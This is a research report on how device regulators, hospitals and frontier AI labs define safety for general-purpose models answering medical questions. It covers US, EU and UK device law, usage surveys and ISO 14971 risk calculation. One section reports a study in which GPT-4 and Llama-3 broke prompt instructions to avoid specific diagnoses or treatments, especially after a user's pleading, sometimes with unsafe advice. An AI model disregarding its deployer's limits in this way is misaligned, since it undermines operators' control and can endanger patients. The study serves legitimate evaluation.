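# How medical regulators, clinics and frontier AI labs define safety, and which uses of general-purpose models none of them covers

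## What does "safe" mean to a medical regulator, a hospital and an AI lab?

General-purpose AI models power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls them foundation models. Their makers did not build them for one stated use, and they can do many kinds of task, from writing code to explaining a blood test. Members of the public and doctors now ask them medical questions in very large numbers.

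Three systems that developed separately bear on whether that is safe. Medical device law covers products, including software, that their makers intend for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose. Clinical governance holds hospitals and other healthcare organisations accountable for the quality and safety of their care. The newest system comes from frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. They publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has one.

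A person with chest pain might ask a general-purpose assistant whether to go to hospital. Some hours later, a doctor might enter the same patient's details into the same model and ask what could be causing the pain.

Before calling the model safe, a device regulator would ask what its maker offers it for, and then whether the evidence shows that it does that job with benefits that outweigh the risks. A hospital would ask whether its doctors may use the model with patients, where the patients' details go, and who checks the answers before anyone acts on them. A frontier lab applying its safety framework would ask whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, a question that does not cover advice about chest pain.

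So the model can pass the lab's test without being assessed by a regulator or a hospital. Suppose the lab finds no dangerous capability that its safeguards cannot handle, and releases the model as a general assistant with no medical claims. The regulator may then have no medical product to review, because the legal test depends heavily, though not entirely, on those claims. No hospital oversees a person using the model at home, and a doctor who uses a personal account on a personal phone gives the hospital nothing to approve or refuse. Conversely, software that reads heart scans can pass FDA review and enter daily use on a ward without any frontier framework applying to it, because it does one narrow task and nobody could use it to build a weapon.

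Labs also work on improving medical answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as better at recognising when urgent care may be needed, which is what the person with chest pain needs from it. OpenAI published this as product news, and the work is separate from its test for catastrophe.

### The model, the product and the use

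Much of the confusion about "safe AI" in medicine comes from treating a model, a product and a use as the same thing. The model is the trained system. The product is what a company builds around the model, including the app, standing instructions, filters and connections to other data. The use is what someone does with the product in a particular case.

One lab's models can be used in very different products. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a family doctor in Miles City, Montana, who uses Oracle Clinical Assist, a tool that runs on OpenAI models and drafts visit notes. OpenAI also sells directly to the public, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the assistant. A drafting tool for doctors and a consumer assistant that can read a user's records can lead to different mistakes, even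 when the underlying models are similar.

Frontier AI labs' safety frameworks mainly cover the model and its safeguards. Device regulators judge a product against its intended use, meaning what the maker intends it to be used for, as shown by the maker's claims, labels and conduct. Hospitals judge how a product is used, at least on their own premises. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, as a hospital might, is usually called a deployer. A person at home who asks a model about chest pain has a supplier but no deployer in this sense.

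ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management, defines most of the terms device engineers use for what can go wrong. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a falsely reassuring answer that attributes the symptoms of a heart attack to a pulled muscle. The harm is the resulting injury, such as heart muscle that dies while the patient waits. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

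A hypothetical example shows how much the risk depends on the use. Suppose 100,000 people with chest pain ask the assistant what to do, 2,000 of them are having a heart attack, and the model wrongly reassures 5% of those, or 100 people. If half of the 100 stay at home as a result, there are 50 dangerous delays. If doctors saw the same patients and consulted the same model, it would make the same 100 mistakes, but the doctors would also have heart tracings and blood tests, and might follow the model against the tests in only five cases. The hazard would be the same, but the risk would be a tenth as large. (In reality the error rate would also change, since doctors describe patients differently from the way patients describe themselves.) The model's error rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether either use is safe.

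Frontier frameworks use capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and mostly don't do this sort of calculation. Each lab defines for itself which extreme harms count as catastrophic.

In this report, the owner of a harm is a party with both the duty and the practical power to find that harm, reduce it and answer for it. A party can easily have one without the other. The doctor in the example has a duty to the patient but no way to find out how often the model misses heart attacks, let alone retrain it. The lab could do both, but it is much less clear whether it has a duty to.

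### How many people ask, and how many doctors

OpenAI reports the biggest numbers, and they are also the hardest to check. In January 2026 it reported, based on anonymised message data, that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT healthcare questions, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so every week. By June OpenAI put the weekly figure above 230 million. That count includes people asking about healthier habits and preparing for appointments as well as symptoms, so most of the questions are probably much less urgent than chest pain.

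Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* (October 2026) analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that 65,689 American adults agreed to share. A language model sorted the conversations by subject. Health was the largest of 28 subjects. It was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, and 49% of participants had at least one conversation that touched on it. On a wider count that includes emotional support, health made up 22% of conversations. About a quarter of those, or roughly one in eighteen of all conversations, were questions about a symptom or condition. The participants were volunteers who already used ChatGPT, so the 49% is weak evidence about the population at large.

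Polls are better for that. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May and found that 29% used AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Its earlier poll, reported in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in June, comes closest to the chest-pain case. In it, 34% said they ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15%, or roughly 40 million people, to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

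OpenAI's own survey found a much higher share, with three in five American adults using AI tools for their health within three months. KFF and Pew asked different questions, yet their results were within a few points of each other, so about a third seems the safer estimate.

OpenAI also emphasizes that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This finding is weaker than it sounds because, if weekends count as out of hours, clinics are open for only 45 of the week's 168 hours, and an even spread of questions would put 73% of them outside those hours. The figure does show that a great many people ask when clinics are closed, as the person with chest pain did.

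The use of chatbots in place of professional care has received more attention in Britain. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March survey of 2,093 adults from an online panel, in which 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP (a family doctor) or another NHS service. Of the 866 respondents who had used AI for health purposes, 39% gave as a main reason that they were unsure whether the problem was serious enough for a GP. Of the same group, 21%, or just under 9% of everyone surveyed, had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot told them. Some of them will have been right not to seek advice, as the King's researchers acknowledge, but the survey cannot show which.

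Figures for doctors need more care because "uses AI" can mean many things. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Its headline figure, that over 80% use AI professionally, includes doctors who are only aware of AI tools in their practice. In the survey, 72% had adopted at least one use of AI in their practice, most commonly summarising research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, and that question covered every kind of AI, not just general-purpose models.

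The British data are closer to the case of the doctor in the example. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,004 UK GPs in January. It found that 52% used generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) in clinical practice, up from 25% a year earlier. Two-thirds of those users named ChatGPT. Most of the work was letters and notes, but 28% of users, or about one in seven of all the GPs who answered, used it for differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms). That share was 47% among users who were locums, who fill in at practices for short periods, and 21% among those who were partners. The numbers are small (31 locums), but the pattern is awkward for clinical governance because practices presumably know less about locums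 than about their other doctors. The GPs were a convenience sample from a doctors' website and each received a £7.50 voucher, so the 52% is at best a rough estimate for the profession.

### Who has power over what

The lab that makes a general-purpose model has the most direct power over it. It can retrain the model, change how it responds to a description of chest pain, or withdraw it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. It describes most risk management in the field as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law. The frameworks do affect releases. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

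Hospitals and clinics can approve or forbid a tool, train staff to use it and discipline those who break the rules, but they can control only the use they know about. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, which uses older data from 2025, found that 13% of GPs used AI tools provided by their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves, and another 4% did both. People in the field call the unsanctioned tools "shadow AI".

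A patient can still be identifiable when a doctor leaves their name out of a chatbot conversation. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, simulated doctors who gave a chatbot one ordinary detail after another about 5,000 synthetic patients, such as age band, sex, main condition and medication. By the end, 80% of the patients matched fewer than five records in a database of 133,262, typically after seven details. To identify a real patient this way, someone would still need the transcript and a set of real records to compare it with. But a hospital that has no contract with the chatbot's provider can know little about who might have the transcript.

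Of the three, regulators have the strongest legal powers but use them on the narrowest set of things. In the UK, makers must register their devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which can order an unsafe one off the market. The EU has no single equivalent. National authorities there appoint notified bodies, mostly private organisations, to assess devices above the lowest risk class and issue the certificates that makers need to sell them. A notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate, but it assesses only the products that makers bring to it, and the national authorities police the rest.

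In the United States, the FDA can demand evidence before sale and reports of injuries afterwards, but only for software functions that meet the statutory definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, none of them appeared to use generative AI. The closest was an app for patients from RecovryAI, to which the FDA gave breakthrough designation in March. That status can speed up review but does not allow the company to sell the app.

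OpenAI has asked the FDA to clarify how consumer AI devices can reach the market. The FDA evaluates devices disease by disease, and OpenAI objects that this could lead the agency to require data on every disease a user might raise, when chest pain alone has many possible causes. OpenAI calls such a requirement neither feasible nor necessary.

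## When does a general-purpose model become a medical device?

In the United States, the EU and Britain, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends people to do with it. The underlying model's performance hardly matters to this classification, so device law can cover a crude symptom checklist but not a model that diagnoses heart attacks better than most doctors. The jurisdictions differ in what they accept as evidence of the maker's intention and in which software they exempt. The person with chest pain and the doctor could therefore be using software that is regulated in one country but not in another.

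### The American test

The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a device as an article intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, as long as it does not work mainly by chemical action. Articles that do are usually drugs. In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and some software that advises clinicians.

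The statute doesn't define "intended", but section 801.4 of the FDA's regulations (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*) defines it as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's claims and advertising, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it, including the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it is neither labelled nor advertised for. *Five ways FDA's new final rule on intended use* (2021), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, quotes the FDA's explanation that it had long treated design as relevant. So a company cannot settle what its product is intended for by writing "not for medical use" in its terms of service.

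The regulation also protects device makers whose customers use a device off-label. If the FDA has authorised the device, or exempted it from premarket notification, the maker's knowledge that health care providers use it for something else does not by itself prove that the maker intends that use. As worded, this protection does not cover a chatbot that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted, and it does not extend to use by patients at home. OpenAI's published count of the people who ask ChatGPT about health could therefore be evidence of intended use. But the regulation permits the FDA to draw that inference but does not require it, and a court might well want evidence beyond the number of users.

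Once a product has a medical purpose, the remaining step is to see whether an exemption applies. The most important one here is for software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's reading of four statutory criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as the leads of a heart monitor.
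2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

Because the third criterion leaves out patients, the FDA says that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. However, the agency often exercises enforcement discretion, declining to enforce the device requirements against products it considers low-risk. Its long-standing policy on mobile medical apps extends this discretion to apps that turn a checklist of symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor. Developers don't have to submit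 these apps for review, even though they are legally devices.

The fourth criterion is hard to meet for software built on a general-purpose model. The FDA recommends that the maker state the intended patient population, describe the data behind the software, and give the results of the studies that validated it. A general-purpose model has no intended patient population, and validating it for every question a doctor might ask would take a great deal of work. The model can explain its answer on request, but the explanation may not give the answer's real basis. The FDA also says that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion however well the maker documents it.

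### What the January 2026 guidance changed

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance documents on decision support and general wellness products without first seeking public comment. It replaced the decision-support document again on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the changes as a way to cut red tape.

The biggest change for clinicians' software concerns single recommendations. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. The FDA still treats such software as a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that produces a differential diagnosis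 from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA does not explain who decides whether only one option is appropriate, but presumably the developer will make the first judgement.

The FDA also removed most of the language that made software for urgent decisions automatically fail the third criterion. Such software still fails the fourth, so the change makes little difference in cases of chest pain.

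Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease is outside the US definition of a medical device. If the maker links the lifestyle to a disease, for instance by promoting exercise to reduce the risk of high blood pressure, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin may now qualify as wellness products if the maker offers the readings only for wellness. The FDA had previously treated blood pressure measurement as inherently medical.

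A product loses wellness status if its labelling or functions refer to specific diseases, prompt specific clinical action or guide treatment. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call a reading abnormal. A good answer to the person with chest pain would fall well outside the policy because it would mention a possible heart attack and advise calling an ambulance, though a vaguer and less useful answer would be closer to qualifying.

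Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. That seems right for general-purpose models. The FDA gave developers of tools for doctors some more freedom, but it kept its position that advice to patients is a device function and did not settle when a general assistant counts as intended for that function.

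### The European test, and where Britain differs

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment. It defines intended purpose by what the maker says on the label and in the instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the clinical evaluation. Unlike the American regulation, it does not list the product's design or the maker's knowledge of actual use as evidence, so on paper a European maker has more control than an American one over whether its product is a device.

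Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, also treat the medical purpose as decisive, whatever technique the software uses. They add that a foundation model doing administrative work can become regulated device software "when it produces patient-specific clinical advice". That wording puts more weight on what the model does, whereas the Regulation starts from what the maker has stated. The two approaches give the same result for a product sold to give clinical advice, but they may give different results for a general assistant.

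The leading judgment is *Snitem and Philips France*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2017 under the directive that preceded the Regulation. The case concerned hospital software that helps doctors prescribe. The Court held that a software function is a medical device if it uses an individual patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even though the software does not act on the body. Because that status applies to the function, parts of the same program that only store or transmit data can remain outside device law.

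The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group turned this case law into a sequence of questions in its software guidance, MDCG 2019-11: whether the software does more than store, transmit or simply search for data, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose of its own. The group's June 2025 revision added examples and kept this basic approach. Whether software is a device does not depend on its potential for harm. In the same conversation, a chatbot can explain what a heart attack is, which would probably not count as benefiting an individual patient, and assess the user's chest pain, which would.

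At the next stage, Rule 11 of the Regulation assigns software to a class based partly on the harm it could cause. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I, where makers generally certify their own products.

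The FDA can look at more evidence than the EU can when deciding what a maker intends its software to do. But the EU covers more of the software that makers openly sell to doctors, because it has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

British law defines a medical device much as EU law does, but its classification rules were looser. Great Britain left the EU with rules based on the older directives, which have no counterpart to Rule 11, so symptom checkers could reach the market in class I. Since 2022, government policy has been to move such software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation. The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) is unusually direct about general-purpose models. It states that a model is unlikely to be a device if its developer directs it only at general purposes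 and makes no medical claims, but is likely to be one if the developer adapts it for medical purposes or claims it is suitable for them.

### Three products for the same chest pain

A general chatbot whose terms state that it does not give medical advice is probably not a device in the EU or Britain, provided that the maker's marketing is consistent with the disclaimer. In the United States, the FDA could try to establish a medical purpose from the chatbot's design and known use, and a function intended to advise patients would then be a device. The agency does not appear to be doing so, and the trade publication MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the FDA's purview.

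Real general assistants are harder to classify than this one. A company's public statements count as evidence in both systems, and OpenAI's include announcements about urgent care and medical records. It is debatable whether OpenAI is offering the assistant for a medical purpose in these announcements or only describing how a general product handles one kind of question.

Now suppose a company puts the same model into an app called "Heart Helper" and invites users to describe their symptoms. The app is a device under all three legal systems. In the United States, it fails the third criterion because its users are patients, and it deals too directly with disease to be a wellness product. The company might argue that the app is only a symptom checklist and deserves enforcement discretion, but free-form advice about a possible heart attack fits that description poorly. In the EU, the app's class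 would depend on how much the maker intends people to rely on its answers. The coordination group's guidance points to class III for software that diagnoses a critical condition, IIb for software that drives the next steps in care, and IIa for software that only informs. All three classes require assessment by a notified body.

The third product is a tool that a company builds on the same model and sells to hospitals. In the EU it is again a device if it analyses individual patients to support diagnosis. In the United States, its regulation depends on how urgent the question it addresses is. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.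 It would also regulate software that uses reported changes on a heart tracing and cardiac enzyme results to find patients who may be having a heart attack.

A tool that lists causes of long-standing chest pain for a clinic might not need review, while one that does the same for an emergency department would. A doctor could type both kinds of question into the same text box within a minute. The company that sells the tool would have to limit it to questions that don't trigger review, because that company is the manufacturer under device law. The lab that supplied the model is not the manufacturer unless it offers the model for medical use itself.

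### Can instructions keep a model on the right side of the line?

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether developers could do this with written instructions. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 a prompt based on the FDA's criteria. The prompt described the model as a decision-support tool, not authorised by the FDA, in a doctor's office. It instructed the model to support clinicians without replacing their judgement, and stated that specific diagnostic or treatment directives would break the rules, especially in severe acute illness. The figures here come from the study's 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*.

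The researchers then asked for advice in five clinical settings: cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They ended with a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran every sequence five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each kind of request.

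Both models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's gave device-like support, meaning a specific diagnosis or treatment. After the intern's plea, 80% of GPT-4's responses and 36% of Llama-3's did so.

The experiment shows that a sentence in a prompt was not a dependable way to confine a model to a permitted use. It covered only two models from May 2024 and five scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how often current products would go beyond a permitted use, and newer models may follow such instructions better. It also does not show that either model was legally a device, because a model's output is at most evidence of what its maker intends.

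Following the rules would not necessarily have made the answers safer. Much of the device-like advice was what a bystander ought to do, such as calling emergency services or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that refused to give this advice would have complied with the rules but been less useful. The preprint describes all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, but its own examples include Llama-3 advising aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding. The experiment mainly measured whether answers were device-like, which is a separate matter from whether they were correct.

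### Should function count for more than a disclaimer?

Stephen Gilbert, Oscar Freyer and colleagues, most of them at the Dresden University of Technology, have argued for several years that regulators should look past disclaimers. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated five million downloads. When users first open the app, it displays a notice that it is no substitute for professional medical advice. It then offers them an "AI Doctor", which runs on GPT-4, with a choice of specialist personas.

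When a tester told the cardiologist persona about chest pain and nausea that had got worse on the stairs, it raised a possible heart problem but recommended booking an appointment and resting in the meantime. Another tester described chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, and the internist persona suggested jet lag. The two physicians who assessed the conversations thought both cases needed immediate medical attention, the second because of a possible blood clot in the lungs. The notice did not prevent dangerous advice in these cases, though three test conversations (the third was about a cancer gene) are too few to estimate an error rate.

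Freyer and colleagues classify the app as a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose. The ordinary legal test already covers it, and the problem is that nobody enforced the law. They also searched app stores and the web in November 2024 and listed 16 health applications built on language models. None had approval as a device in the EU or the United States, though some, such as a tool for writing clinical notes, may not have needed approval.

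The harder cases are products whose makers avoid medical claims. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* evaluated customised versions of ChatGPT, including one called "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)" with more than 200,000 conversations. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that models which provide therapy-like functions belong under device law. It cites documented harms, including suicides, among people who used language models for mental health. On this view, the risk to users comes from what the system does, and a label such as "non-medical" does not reduce it. A test that relies too heavily on labels also rewards makers for not mentioning uses they know to be common.

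One argument against treating a general-purpose model as a medical device is that a maker cannot answer for every use of a general tool. People also look up chest pain in search engines, and few would want an entire search engine to go through device review. The Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in *Brain Products* (2012), a dispute about equipment that recorded brain activity. It held that such a product is not a medical device if its maker does not intend it for medical purposes. Device law also requires a maker to identify and reduce the risks of a defined use. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the models' general capabilities conflict with this approach, even after a developer has adapted a model to one medical task. OpenAI has raised a similar difficulty, complaining that the FDA evaluates devices disease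 by disease. A company facing that burden might block health questions, and some people with chest pain would then not be told to call an ambulance.

This reply is persuasive for uses that a maker neither seeks nor could reasonably foresee. It is much weaker for questions about chest pain when the maker counts the health questions, trains the model to answer them better and announces the improvement. The remaining disagreement is whether knowing about a use and investing in it amounts to intending it. The American regulation gives the FDA room to conclude that it does, but the European definition gives authorities less room unless they rely on the maker's announcements.

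Regulators can regulate an assistant's medical function without regulating the whole assistant. Under *Snitem*, authorities can treat one function of a program as a device, and the FDA has a policy for products that combine device and non-device functions. Both approaches work best when the medical function is a clearly separate module. In a general chatbot, the same model answers every question in the same window, so someone would first have to separate the medical function from the rest. The Weissman experiment suggests that giving the model an instruction is a poor way to do this.

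### UpDoc, and whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, has a boundary of this kind. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281) through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc's comparison product was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator.

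According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a health care provider first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing or by talking to the "UpDoc Agent". A separate part of the software computes the next dose from the provider's settings. Unless the provider specifies otherwise, the adjustment stays within 20%, so a patient on 20 units could move to between 16 and 24. The FDA also cleared a plan for later changes to the app, on condition that the dosing logic remains deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

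According to the company's summary, published with the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A patient who reports unexpected chest pain should therefore get a fixed instruction, whereas a general chatbot would compose its own answer.

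Neither FDA document mentions a language model or generative AI. The claim that UpDoc contains one comes from the company. *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026), a report by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, says that UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 as the first for medical software with patient-facing language models. But a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive some time after August that the agency had not yet authorised a generative device. The FDA had published a discussion paper on such devices that month.

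The two statements are compatible if the FDA classifies UpDoc by the function it reviewed, dose calculation, and treats the conversation as a way of entering data. This is the most likely explanation, although the department did not offer it. On the public record, the FDA has cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to, but has not authorised a language model to make the clinical decision. Patients may still encounter generative AI in products that the FDA has not authorised. MedTech Dive reports that the TEMPO pilot exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data, and that one participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent.

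The conversation still carries some risk even though the language model does not set the dose. The calculator uses whatever the conversation service has recorded, and the app locks only if the service registers a symptom. A patient who calls chest pressure "a bit of heartburn" therefore relies on the software to log it as a symptom. UpDoc's maker tested the software, its cybersecurity and how well people could use it, and the FDA cleared the product without any clinical testing.

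## How does a device maker show that a product is safe enough?

Once a product counts as a medical device, its maker has to show that the risks are acceptable. The usual method comes from ISO 14971, the source of the definitions of hazard and risk given earlier. The current edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), applies to software as well as hardware. ISO confirmed it in March 2025.

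The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a device can injure some people and still be safe by this definition. It does not set the acceptable level of risk. Each maker has to write its own objective criteria, which have to reflect regulations, other standards and the state of the art. This limits makers' freedom, but two makers of similar products could in principle still reach different answers.

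### From intended use to monitoring

Van Vroonhoven, who led the international working group on the ISO 14971 standard, details the process in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The maker begins with a plan that includes the criteria for acceptable risk. Writing them down first makes it harder to relax them after seeing the results.

Suppose the maker of Heart Helper, the hypothetical app from the previous section, now offers it for every kind of symptom. The maker first documents the app's intended use, including its medical purpose, its patients and users, and where they will use it. The purpose might be to tell adults at home how urgently they need care. The maker then adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the maker does not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, parents will ask about their babies, and some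 users will ask whether to double a dose. The maker cannot ignore a predictable use just because the instructions forbid it.

Next, the maker identifies the hazards and works out how each could lead to a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard. For Heart Helper, one hazard is a falsely reassuring answer. The hazardous situation arises when someone having a heart attack believes the answer and stays at home. One hazard can lead to several such situations, and one situation can end in anything from a full recovery to death. Van Vroonhoven advises makers to assess these as separate risks, including the milder harms, which may be common enough to pose a greater risk than the worst case.

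For each hazardous situation, the maker estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability of harm can be split into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Together they give the probability of harm, which many makers plot against severity on a chart. A maker might classify a rare minor injury as negligible and a frequent fatal one as unacceptable, with a band in between where it has to look for ways to reduce the risk further.

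If a risk is unacceptable, the maker has to reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways to do this. The best is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible. For example, Heart Helper's maker could stop the model from writing any answer about chest pain and have the app display a fixed instruction to call an ambulance. The next best is a protective measure, such as a separate program that checks each conversation for danger signs. Warnings and training come last, presumably because they work only if people heed them. The maker then has to verify that each control is in place and works.

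If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is still unacceptable and the maker cannot practicably reduce it further, the maker may weigh it against the medical benefit. If the benefit is too small, the maker has to change or abandon the device, or narrow its intended use. Even when each risk passes on its own, the maker has to judge all of them together against the benefits, since many small risks can add up to a large one. The maker also has to tell users about any significant residual risks.

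After a device goes on sale, the maker has to actively collect information about how it performs, including public information about similar products, rather than wait for complaints. Device law adds duties to report serious incidents. If the maker discovers a new hazard, or finds that a known risk is larger than it estimated, it has to reopen the analysis and may have to act on devices already in use.

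### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented. Suppose people hold 1,000,000 conversations a month with Heart Helper about symptoms, and 1% of these concern an emergency. The app wrongly reassures 5% of the people with emergencies, 40% of those follow its advice, and the delay seriously harms 10% of those who do. The last column shows the results if the maker adds a safeguard that cuts the rate of wrong reassurance from 5% to 1%.

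| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations a month | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Emergencies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Emergencies wrongly reassured | 500 | 100 |
| Users who then follow the advice | 200 | 40 |
| Serious harms from delay | 20 | 4 |
| Needless referrals among the other 990,000 | 19,800 | 39,600 |

Without the safeguard, P1 is 200 in a million conversations, because that is how often a person with an emergency stays at home on the app's advice. P2 is 10%, so multiplying the two gives 20 serious harms per million conversations, or 2 in 100,000.

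Whether that sounds acceptable depends a good deal on how the maker expresses it. The same 20 harms can be stated as 1 in every 500 emergencies or as 240 people harmed a year. The standard lets makers state probabilities per use, per device or within a population. For an app whose most important task is to recognise emergencies, the rate per emergency seems less misleading than the rate per conversation, because extra questions about colds would lower the rate per conversation without helping anyone who was having a heart attack.

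The benefit is harder to estimate than the harm. Without the safeguard, the app gives the right advice in 9,500 emergencies, but many of those people would have sought help anyway. Suppose that 200 of them, about 2%, would otherwise have stayed at home, and that the delay would also have seriously harmed 10% of those 200. The app would then prevent 20 serious harms a month, as many as it causes. If 10% of the 9,500 would have stayed at home, it would prevent 95. The maker therefore needs to know what users would have done without the app, which it cannot learn from records of the conversations alone.

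### A safeguard can create new risks

The safeguard prevents 16 serious harms a month, a reduction of 80%. But suppose it works by making the app more cautious with everyone, so that needless referrals rise from 2% to 4% of the 990,000 conversations that are not about emergencies. That adds 19,800 needless referrals a month, or nearly 1,240 for each serious harm prevented.

Most needless referrals will probably cause no injury, only a few lost hours and some worry for the user. But a few could lead to an unnecessary procedure that goes wrong, and needless referrals may crowd emergency departments and delay treatment for other patients, whom the standard also protects. If more than about 1 in 1,240 of the extra referrals ended in serious harm, the safeguard would cause serious harm more often than it prevented it.

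False alarms could also make users less likely to believe the app when it is right. With the safeguard, the app correctly advises 9,900 people with emergencies to seek help. If the false alarms led an extra 160 of them (1.6%) to ignore that advice and stay at home, and delay again harmed a tenth of those, that would add 16 harms, as many as the safeguard prevented. A test that measured only how often the app missed emergencies would not detect this effect.

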